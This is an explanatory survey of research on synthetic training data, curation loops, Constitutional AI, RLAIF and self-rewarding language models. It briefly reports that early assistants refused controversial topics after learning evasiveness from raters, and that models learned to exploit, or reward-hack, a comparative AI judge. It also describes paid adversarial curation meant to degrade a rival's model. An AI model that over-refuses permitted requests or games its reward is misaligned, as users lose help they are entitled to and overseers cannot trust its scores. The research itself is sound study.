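There are few public figures for the share of synthetic text in large training runs, but one can be calculated from Olmo 3's documentation. Sources labelled synthetic made up more than half of the text in its short second run of text prediction, but only about 1 per cent of the text in the first and second runs combined. Such a figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage of training it covers.

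Microsoft's Phi models relied much more on textbook-style synthetic text. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argued that such text is especially good for reasoning when a large training budget brings diminishing returns from web pages. They also acknowledged that it could weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

### Rewriting human documents

Rephrasing did better than textbook writing in these experiments, perhaps because it changes the wording and organisation of a human-written page but keeps its names, events and arguments. A textbook chapter generated from a few keywords has to take nearly all its content from the generator, including any factual gaps and errors.

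*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a method that also starts from existing documents. It turns ordinary training text into new datasets, and its developers tried it on mathematical reasoning. They argue for doing this at scale because the web holds a huge and varied supply of source material. These methods still need human-written pages, but they stretch the supply further because a developer can produce several exercises or versions from one page.

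Token editing changes much less. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes a procedure in which a language model reads a human document and calculates the probability of each token given the ones before it. A threshold p then decides what happens:

- if the token's probability is below p, the program keeps the human writer's token
- if it is p or higher, the program draws a token from the model's own predictions

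In the sentence "The abbot paid the mason in eels," a model would probably give the second "the" a high probability, so the program might redraw it and would usually get "the" again. "Eels" would have a very low probability, so the program would keep it. Token editing thus varies human text while keeping the unusual choices that disappear first in a self-consuming loop, and raising the threshold preserves more of the original. But each edited document requires a human document of about the same length, so the method does little to help a developer who has run out of human text.

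### Avoiding collapse and matching fresh human text

A loop can converge on the truth and still waste most of its data. Turgeman and Tirer calculated how quickly the error of the estimated mean falls as the pool grows. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples in the pool. This is the same rate as with real data alone, though the error is larger by a constant factor. If more than half is synthetic, the rate becomes:

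squared error ∝ 1 / N^(2 × real share)

With real data alone, halving the error takes twice as many samples. With 75 per cent synthetic data it takes four times as many, with 90 per cent it takes 32 times as many, and with 99 per cent it takes about a million billion times as many. When the synthetic share is high, the error rises before it falls. In the simulations, which started from 20 real samples, the error first rose by 25 per cent when 90 per cent of each batch was synthetic.

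When the pool reaches a million samples and is 90 per cent synthetic, it contains about 100,000 real samples but gives an estimate only about as accurate as 100 real samples alone would. Discarding the generated samples, if someone could identify them, would make the estimate about as accurate as 100,000 real samples allow. This case is extreme because the starting set is small and the generated samples that follow copy its errors.

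Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on mixtures of small photographs and its own output. Whenever the mixture included new real images, later generations produced better images than the first, but the gain shrank as the synthetic share rose. With a large synthetic share, quality stopped improving after a while, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

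In their theory, the generated samples come from a model fitted to the same pool, so they contain no new information about the truth. The theory leaves out synthetic text from a separate language model, which has learned from many other documents and can rephrase a badly written web page into clear prose. This may be why Kang and colleagues got better results when they replaced a third of their fresh web text with the same amount of rephrased text. The advantage disappeared when they replaced all of it. Their web pages were unfiltered, however, and rephrasing partly serves as a quality filter, so the gain over carefully selected human writing could be much smaller.

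## How choosing among outputs adds a preference to synthetic data

Choosing among a model's samples adds information that its training data did not contain, while the samples alone add none. When a person picks one of four generated images, the choice shows which one that person likes best. The next model can therefore improve even though it trains only on generated images, but it also learns the chooser's taste, whether or not anyone intended it to.

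The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains these enlarged images, so anyone who trains on it also trains on the users' choices.

### Retraining on the chosen outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which every round has three steps:

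1. The model generates K outputs.
2. A user picks one of them. The chance of picking output x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r for all K outputs, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to K.
3. The next model learns to imitate the picks.

The next model never sees a reward score or a rejected output. When K is very large, its distribution is the old one multiplied by e^r and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

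new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old outputs)

After t rounds of curation, each output's original probability has been multiplied by e^(t × r), where r is the output's reward. The ideal result of RLHF is the starting model's distribution multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. So t rounds of curation give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, and each further round is equivalent to lowering the penalty. A developer who keeps retraining on users' favourites is doing preference training without a reward model.

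Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × variance of e^r / highest possible e^r

The reward thus rises quickly while people like some outputs much more than others, and it stops rising when all the remaining outputs are tied for the highest reward. These outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another in this theory, which assumes a model of unlimited capacity and ignores sampling error. Curation can't bring back an output that the model has stopped producing.

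### An example with two kinds of answer

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer, brief and detailed, equally often. Users prefer brief answers, and e^r is twice as high for a brief answer as for a detailed one. With many candidates to choose from, each round doubles the odds of a brief answer. The share of brief answers rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89, 94 and then 97 per cent over five rounds, so users who liked brief answers only twice as much hardly ever see a detailed one.

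The share grows more slowly when there are fewer candidates. If users choose between two answers at a time, it reaches about 86 per cent after five rounds, though it still approaches 100 per cent with more rounds.

Original data stops the takeover. If half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution, the share p of brief answers changes like this:

next p = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2p / (1 + p)

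It settles where the next p equals the current one, at about 64 per cent. The amount of original data determines how strongly the preference shows in the long run:

| Original data in each round | Long-run share of brief answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 52% |

Original data corrects errors when users choose among outputs, as it does in the uncurated loop, but it also limits how far the model shifts toward what users prefer, so a developer has to decide how much of that shift to allow. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with some original data in every round, the average of e^r stays above its starting level. They also bounded how far the model moves from the original distribution, but only when curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. With four outputs, that means less than a quarter.

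Experiments tested the theory on a model that generates small photographs in ten categories. An image classifier stood in for the users, and each round kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images. When the reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever label it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any category, but the categories became increasingly unequal in size because the classifier is more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the images in each round were real, the categories stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

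A developer who filters for a neutral-sounding quality such as clarity could cause the same kind of shift without noticing, because the average score would still rise as expected.

### What an imperfect filter must achieve

Curation can also mean removing wrong answers, and the filter need not be a person. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good such a filter must be. In their theory a model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, a filter discards some of the labelled examples, and a new model learns from the rest. The outcome depends on how often the generator is wrong and on the shares of right and wrong labels that the filter lets through. Training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below a breakdown point:

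breakdown point = 1 / (1 + share of wrong labels kept / share of right labels kept)

This means that right labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of the right labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 75 per cent. If the generator is wrong 70 per cent of the time, filtering 1,000 labels leaves 270 right and 210 wrong, and training succeeds. If it is wrong 80 per cent of the time, filtering leaves 180 right and 240 wrong, and training fails. The breakdown point is 50 per cent without a filter and 100 per cent with a perfect one.

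With unlimited data, the new model's accuracy drops from 100 per cent to zero at the breakdown point. The drop is less abrupt with limited data, but when the filter is weak, training on more data can make the model worse. In one simulation, a model trained on about 10,000 examples that had passed a weak filter did better than models trained on more of them.

Feng and colleagues then trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1 per cent of the truth for 20 per cent of the problems. When the model produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60 per cent of the problems, but the candidate the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19 per cent. The model often produced a good answer without ranking it first, so an outside check could improve the selection.

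They used this model to generate training data for new ones. Training on ten million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from, produced a worse model than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 65 per cent, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every right answer and about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues call this breakdown point close to the generator's error rate, but an accuracy of 20 per cent implies an error rate of 80 per cent. At that error rate, about two thirds of the answers the filter kept were still wrong. The two-class theory may be too strict here because an eigenvalue that is off by 2 per cent counts as wrong but still helps train the model.

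Their other experiment used news articles with summaries by professional writers. They trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of the articles and had it summarise all of them. They then compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

| How the summaries were chosen | Result |
|---|---|
| At random | Worse than the generator at equal data size, nearly level with more data |
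| Most words in common with the human summary | Better than the generator in every setting |
| Most probable according to Llama 2 itself | Better than the generator |
| Most probable according to Llama 3, a stronger summariser | About the same as random choice |

A model trained on an eighth of the generated summaries, chosen for their overlap with the human ones, did better than a model trained on all the human summaries. But this filter needs a human summary of every article, so it doesn't reduce the amount of human writing needed. The final test also counted words shared with human summaries, which favours a filter that selects for them.

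Llama 3's failure shows that a model that writes better doesn't necessarily filter better. A filter has to distinguish the generator's good answers from its bad ones, and a developer can measure that ability on a small checked sample before training. Feng and colleagues trace Llama 2's success at filtering its own work to the articles. The generator had learned from an eighth of them, but its selections came from the whole collection, so the new model saw human-written articles that the old one had not.

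### Choosers who want something else

Users don't all choose in good faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival trains its next model on them. The same mathematics covers users who are careless or have different tastes. A fixed share of the picks follows a second reward, and the question is whether the average reward still rises by the other users' standard.

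Wei and Zhang's answer depends on the covariance of the two groups' values of e^r, which is positive if the groups tend to like the same outputs. If the covariance is positive or zero, the first group's reward keeps rising towards its maximum. If it is negative, the reward may still rise, but this is no longer guaranteed. In the example of brief and detailed answers, suppose some users prefer detailed answers by the same two to one. The covariance is then negative, yet brief answers still replace detailed ones completely if these users make fewer than a third of the picks. If they make 40 per cent of the picks, brief answers settle at 80 per cent of the outputs, and if they make 50 per cent, each kind makes up half.

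Original data is a weak defence against hostile choosers. Suppose 40 per cent of the picks come from people who prefer detailed answers by ten to one. Brief answers then fall to about 27 per cent, even though most picks come from people who prefer them. If half of each round's data is original, brief answers recover to about 45 per cent, still below where they started. The original data pulls the model back towards the old mixture, but it does not show which new picks to trust. Wei and Zhang likewise conclude that adding real data is not enough, so a platform would also have to find out who is choosing and why.

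### Models that train on each other's output

These results all concern a single model that learns from its own output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that learn from their own and each other's output. Each trains on a mixture of real data, unfiltered generated data and curated data, and the generated part may come from either model. If the real share is large enough, the pair settles at a stable point. More curation raises the reward for a single model, but giving one of the pair slightly more curated data at this stable point can lower it, because the effects of curation pass through the other model and come back changed.

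Suppose a text model writes captions for an image model's pictures, and the image model learns from those captions. Curation makes the captions livelier by 1 unit but also reduces their detail by 2. On each trip through the image model, 60 per cent of any change in detail comes back as a change in liveliness, and the reverse is also true. The long-run changes satisfy two equations:

liveliness = 1 + 0.6 × detail

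detail = −2 + 0.6 × liveliness

The solution is −0.31 for liveliness and −2.19 for detail. Users who keep picking livelier captions end up with duller ones than if they had made no choices. If the models had not shared data, liveliness would have risen by the full unit.

Zhang and colleagues give a worked example with the same reversal, but with their numbers, repeated retraining would push the models away from the stable point instead of towards it. Their experiments are better evidence. They trained two image generators on the same ten categories of photographs, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Raising the curated share of the warm model's data from 50 to 60 per cent improved its score as long as no more than 30 per cent of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where the cool model's share was larger.

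In this experiment, a formula that measured colour made the choices, not people. The two preferences were directly opposed, and adding curated images also reduced the share of real images from 50 to 40 per cent, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of curation. Many outputs became nearly uniform patches of colour. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, enough to show that more curation does not always help. The theory covers two models and small changes, and it assumes a smooth training problem with a single best solution, which large neural networks do not have. How often the effect occurs in practice is unknown. The most plausible real case Zhang and colleagues give is a set of models in which one learns from choices that reward helpfulness and another from choices that reward caution.

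In a further experiment, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each was trained entirely on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each began to handle the other's kind of text differently. A developer who tested each model only on its intended task would have missed this damage.

### Users whose tastes follow the model

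Every loop so far has assumed that people's tastes stay put. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them change. They describe each output by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and give users a matching list of preferences. An output's reward depends on how closely the two lists match. After each round, the users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of what the model now produces:

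new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the model's output

(This β is the speed at which tastes change, not the penalty in RLHF.)

If the model trains only on curated output, any single output can become the only one the model produces and the one users prefer. An output will win if it starts with a large enough lead in both how often the model produces it and how much users like it, provided no other output has the same features. If users' tastes were fixed, the winner would at least be what they liked best at the start. Because their tastes change here, the winner may be whatever had a head start, and users will still end up giving it the highest possible score. A satisfaction survey at the end would therefore show complete success in every case, even if the model's output had turned people away from what they originally wanted.

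Real data can prevent this too. Wei and colleagues proved that with enough of it in each round, the model and its users reach the same final state wherever they start. The proof requires an extreme amount of real data. Even if users choose almost at random, curated data can make up at most a sixth of each round. With the less random choices in the experiments, the limit is less than one example in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that the proof relies on worst-case figures, and much less real data was enough in practice.

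The experiments again used generated photographs and simulated users. With only curated images, users who initially preferred aeroplanes got a model that produced over 95 per cent aeroplanes after 20 rounds, while those who preferred cats got cats. With 90 per cent real images, all ten categories stayed close to equal in both cases. These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so users kept most of their original taste after 20 rounds, and fixed preferences would have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues report that a faster rate of change altered how quickly tastes shifted but not the general pattern. They cite studies in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's opinions, but their own model of how tastes change has not been fitted to data from real users.

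Their most practical result concerns which real data to collect. They set a target of at least 8 per cent each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and gave each category a price, with these four the most expensive. When half of each round's data was real images spread evenly over the ten categories, all four missed the target. When a third was real images chosen with the target in mind, all four met it, at a total cost about 7 per cent higher. Evenly spread real images also met the target when they made up 80 per cent of the data, but they cost about 50 per cent more than the targeted selection.

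## AI feedback in place of human raters

When a language model instead of a person chooses among outputs, the model trained on those choices learns the judge's preferences. An AI judge might apply a sensible standard badly or apply one that people would reject. Most experiments have tested how well judges apply a standard that people gave them.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained its earlier assistants on two sets of human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. These assistants often refused to discuss controversial subjects, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles.

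Bai and colleagues start with a model trained only to be helpful, which will assist with almost any request. If a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. A program then prompts the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the program prompts the model to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. The program produces four successive revisions for each prompt, drawing one of the principles at random each time. The researchers then fine-tune a base model on all the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

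The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Reward models trained on human comparisons scored later revisions higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without a critique.

The next stage follows the RLHF procedure, but with a language model as the judge. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge, usually a base model, reads the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for A and B become the label, so a close call can be recorded as 55 per cent for A rather than simply as a win for A. A reward model then learns from these labels and the human ones.

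| Data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for help | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |

People made about 43 per cent of the comparisons. For the final training, Bai and colleagues added nearly a million model-written prompts.

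In some runs the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers used the helpful model for this because it reasoned better than the base model, so human comparisons had shaped the judge as well. The reasoning usually led the judge to assign probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Training on these labels made the model's answers more extreme, so the researchers limited every label to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99 per cent label corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 between the reward model's scores, and a 60 per cent label to a difference of only 0.4.

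Crowdworkers compared the finished models in open-ended conversations. They found the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained with human harmlessness labels, and it lost little helpfulness.

The human and AI judges followed different instructions. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones if both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers who had supplied the earlier harmlessness labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. The model trained on their labels therefore lost points for evasiveness it had learned from them. Still, the result shows a practical advantage of written principles. A developer who changes one can have the AI judge relabel every pair of answers, whereas existing human labels continue to reflect the old instructions.

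Training for too long against the reward model sometimes made the language model harsh with users, or led it to answer hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel pairs of answers that people had already compared in existing datasets. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators then ranked the trained models' outputs on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in conversation.

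| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

For a third task, giving harmless replies, the evaluators rated each reply separately. They judged 88 per cent of replies harmless after training with AI feedback, 76 per cent after training with human feedback and 64 per cent before either.

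The evaluators showed no statistically significant preference between the two kinds of feedback for summaries or helpful dialogue, although such a test can miss a small difference.

The AI and human labels matched less closely than the final results did. The judge agreed with the human rater on 78 per cent of summary pairs, and with the best prompts it agreed on about 69 per cent of the helpful replies and 72 per cent of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues point out that human raters of these summaries agreed with each other only 73 to 77 per cent of the time. That comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence.

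A reward model can still learn from a judge that often disagrees with human raters. If the judge sometimes wrongly favours the longer summary and sometimes the shorter one, its errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. A consistent bias does not cancel, and the reward model learns it as part of what makes an answer good. The cancelling of errors may explain why a much weaker judge was still useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human raters on only 62.7 per cent of summaries, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent, yet evaluators preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68 per cent of the time.

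Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. During training, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. In 60 per cent of comparisons, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with the same small judge and a separate reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so it becomes less reliable as training changes the answers.

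For helpful dialogue, the same model judged the answers and was the starting point for training, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time. The model could evidently identify better answers than it usually produced.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two brought no improvement over human labels alone. They warned that AI feedback could pass on and amplify the biases of the model providing it, and they recommended trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment, which their own tasks did not cover.

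### How much a stronger judge contributes

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the models that learned from its labels. Part of the benefit of AI feedback may therefore come from access to a better model, and a developer could get that part more simply by training on the better model's answers.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation on a recipe then common among developers of open models. A model first imitated answers written by GPT-3.5, then learned from comparisons made by GPT-4, a stronger model. They compared this with having GPT-4 write the example answers. Both versions used the same prompts, but the version with feedback used 10 per cent of them for imitation and the rest for comparisons.

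Feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points over training them to imitate GPT-3.5. Training them to imitate GPT-4, without any feedback, did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude gave similar results. The test should have favoured feedback, since the same model made the training comparisons and judged the final answers, using the same instructions.

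Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible answers ranked by quality. A weak student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and a strong teacher's around the 80th. A student that imitates the teacher ends up near the 80th percentile. A student that learns from comparisons of its own answers improves but remains well below the teacher, because it produces hardly any excellent answers to reinforce.

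In another experiment, Mistral 7B and Llama 7B each learned from comparisons of their own answers and, separately, from comparisons of the other model's answers. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 per cent with its own answers and 68.5 per cent with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0 per cent with its own answers and 47.6 per cent with Mistral 7B's. The win rate depended far more on the base model than on whose answers were compared.

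These experiments included no human labels, so they do not show that people give better feedback than models. They suggest that developers replaced the human raters in RLHF with a model without asking whether the procedure still made sense. People find comparing answers easier than writing them, but a capable language model can write a good answer directly, and this may even take less compute than comparing two long ones.

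But a stronger judge cannot be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' model improved at helpful dialogue when it served as its own judge. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to the recipes they tested, and expect AI feedback to be more useful when the model already produces some excellent answers and the judge can identify them.

Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced. According to Lambert, language models became dependable judges only with GPT-4 and its successors, and academic studies have since found that AI preference data performs about as well as human data. Models can still learn to exploit these better judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a preliminary test in which a judge compared two solutions to a problem with correct and incorrect answers, then rewarded the one it judged better. Models learned to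 exploit this judge faster than one that assessed each solution separately, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues relied mainly on such comparisons, though for tasks where correctness was not the main concern.

### A model that judges its own answers

A fixed judge may eventually limit the model it trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues argue that human raters could become a limit for the same reason, and that training superhuman systems will require superhuman feedback. They therefore had one model answer prompts and judge its own answers, hoping it would improve at both.

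They started with the base model Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They added 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model gave answers scores out of five with its reasons. A judging example entered the training set only if its scores put the answers in the same order as human raters had. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
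2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for direct preference optimisation.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Yuan and colleagues measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also checked how often the model ranked pairs of answers the same way people had.

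| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| After the human-based examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% |

In each round, the model's answers improved by about five points, but its judging improved much less. Before it saw any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. Training on examples filtered by human rankings raised this by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding together added another 3. Agreement with people is an awkward measure for this project, because a judge better than people would sometimes have to disagree with them.

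Some of the improvement in answers may reflect their length, which more than doubled on average over the two rounds, because AI judges tend to favour longer answers. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and scores on some knowledge tests fell, including a drop from 35.5 to 31.9 on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall.

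Human input went beyond the 3,200 examples, because the fixed model that wrote the prompts was Llama 2-Chat, which its developers had trained with more than a million human annotations.

### Why the gains shrink

Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-rewarding and expected the gains to level off. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and much smaller model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 started at 6 per cent and rose with each round, to 11, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent. The first two rounds each added about five points, and the last two together added four. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and then fell to 8.8, a drop within the margin of error.

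Wang and colleagues trace the slowdown to the preference pairs. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so there is less and less difference for it to learn from. In direct preference optimisation, the change that one pair makes to the model is proportional to:

(1 − P) × (direction that makes the preferred answer more probable − direction that makes the rejected answer more probable)

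P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula currently gives the preferred answer. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, the two directions almost cancel and the model barely changes, however confident the judge is. Over the four rounds, the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by a separate model, shrank ninefold.

The remedy takes bad examples from an older model and good examples from a newer one. If the original model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst, it becomes the rejected answer. The method also trains a temporary, slightly better model and uses its best answer as the preferred one if that scores higher. With about the same amount of computing, the win rate reached 29.4 per cent instead of 19.7. Using only the original model's bad answers, without the temporary model, gave 29.1 per cent after four rounds, so most of the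 improvement came from using old outputs for contrast.

The remedy helped the largest model much less. Llama 3.1 70B reached 33.7 per cent with it and 32.9 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding, so either the pairs were not the main obstacle at that size or the remedy did not fix them. The quality of the judge also limits the results. Both methods improved substantially when a separate judge with 13 billion parameters replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's own judgements. A judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as the model itself.

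All these scores come from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, so they show that a stronger AI judge rated the answers highly. It is also unclear how much human judgement the experiment retained. Wang and colleagues kept examples of judging only if GPT-4o's ranking matched what they call the original human ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, but Lambert lists UltraFeedback as the first prominent synthetic preference dataset.

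### Where the standard comes from

AI judges can replace people in applying a standard to pairs of answers, at least for ordinary summaries and conversations. None of these experiments shows that they can replace people in setting the standard. Lee and colleagues' best prompt for judging summaries resembled the instructions given to human raters. Yuan and colleagues told their model to award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

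The wording of such instructions can matter more than further training. Yuan and colleagues compared two prompts on the same model, both with a five-point scale. Agreement with human rankings was 65.1 per cent with their own prompt, which was based on adding up points, and 26.6 per cent with an alternative based on descriptions of quality levels. They could tell which prompt was better only because they had the human rankings.

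Some researchers use no written instructions. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. The paper calls this an entirely self-contained loop and cites work in which such rewards did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

In the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, a penalty weight of 1 means that each round with this reward squares the odds between any two answers. If a model gives one answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the more common answer rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. This makes the model more reliable if it is usually right, but if the more common answer is wrong, the model comes to give it nearly every time. The reward is based on the model's existing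 probabilities, which it learned from human text and earlier training.

Bai and colleagues see written principles as an improvement on human labels because anyone can read a list of 16 principles and object to one, while nobody can summarise tens of thousands of separate choices. But a short principle leaves much to the AI judge's interpretation. A reader may approve of favouring what a "wise" person would say without knowing which of two answers about abortion or assisted dying the judge will consider wiser. That depends on the judge's training and isn't recorded in the list.

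Developers now use AI judges for much more than comparing pairs. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes their spread into evaluation and into scoring answers against rubrics (lists of criteria) for tasks with no automatic check. A recent example is the training of Composer 2.5, Cursor's programming model. A model reviews records of its own attempts at programming tasks, using a prompt that lists common bugs, and its written feedback guides further training. The list sets what the reviewer looks for, much as Anthropic's principles did.

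Lambert also reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as an advantage over their competitors. The companies may know of differences that public benchmarks miss, or they may be protecting an expensive asset that matters less than it used to. Lambert adds that people still have to create the benchmarks and their reference answers, even when AI judges do the scoring.

Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured evasive answers, so an AI judge that predicted their labels perfectly would have favoured them too. The researchers decided that a good assistant should explain its objections instead, which shows why someone has to be able to change the standard. They also acknowledged that they had chosen their 16 principles ad hoc for research, and that a wider group should revise them.

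## The errors of human raters and of AI judges

Anthropic's crowdworkers applied a flawed standard, but judges also make mistakes when they apply a sound one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is error that varies randomly from label to label, and bias is error that pushes the labels in the same direction.

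The rule comes from experience rather than measurement. In *Lecture 7*, slides for a talk in his course, Lambert calls it colloquial and traces it to early debates about AI feedback. He adds that no study has mapped the best balance of human and AI labels across all subjects.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose people on average prefer answer B to answer A by 0.1 on some scale, and individual labels vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n labels then has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of 1/√n. With 400 labels this is 0.05. The true preference is two standard errors from zero, so the average favours B about 98 per cent of the time.

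Suppose an AI judge's labels vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but have a bias of 0.15 towards A. They then favour A by 0.05 on average.

| Number of labels | Chance that human labels favour B | Chance that AI labels favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 40% |
| 25 | 69% | 11% |
| 100 | 84% | 1% |
| 400 | 98% | Almost none |

More human labels make the right answer more likely, and more AI labels make the wrong one more certain.

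The AI judge does much better when the answers are further apart. If people prefer B by 0.5, the judge's labels favour B by 0.35 on average, and a single AI label is right 96 per cent of the time. Matching that accuracy would take about 12 human labels. Lambert's prices for 2026 are a dollar or more for a human label and less than a cent for an AI one. At those prices, the AI judge is far better value for clear differences, while human labels are worth their price when the difference is smaller than the judge's bias.

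The example assumes that human labels have no bias. This is true by definition if the developer only wants to know what people similar to the raters choose when asked. It may be false if the developer wants to know what people would choose after careful thought, or what would serve them well. If it is false, the developer has to compare the raters' bias with the AI judge's, and the raters' bias isn't necessarily smaller.

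### Raters without a settled preference

Some labels don't record a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) build on this finding in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where they look for similar behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people give scores on a 100-point scale.

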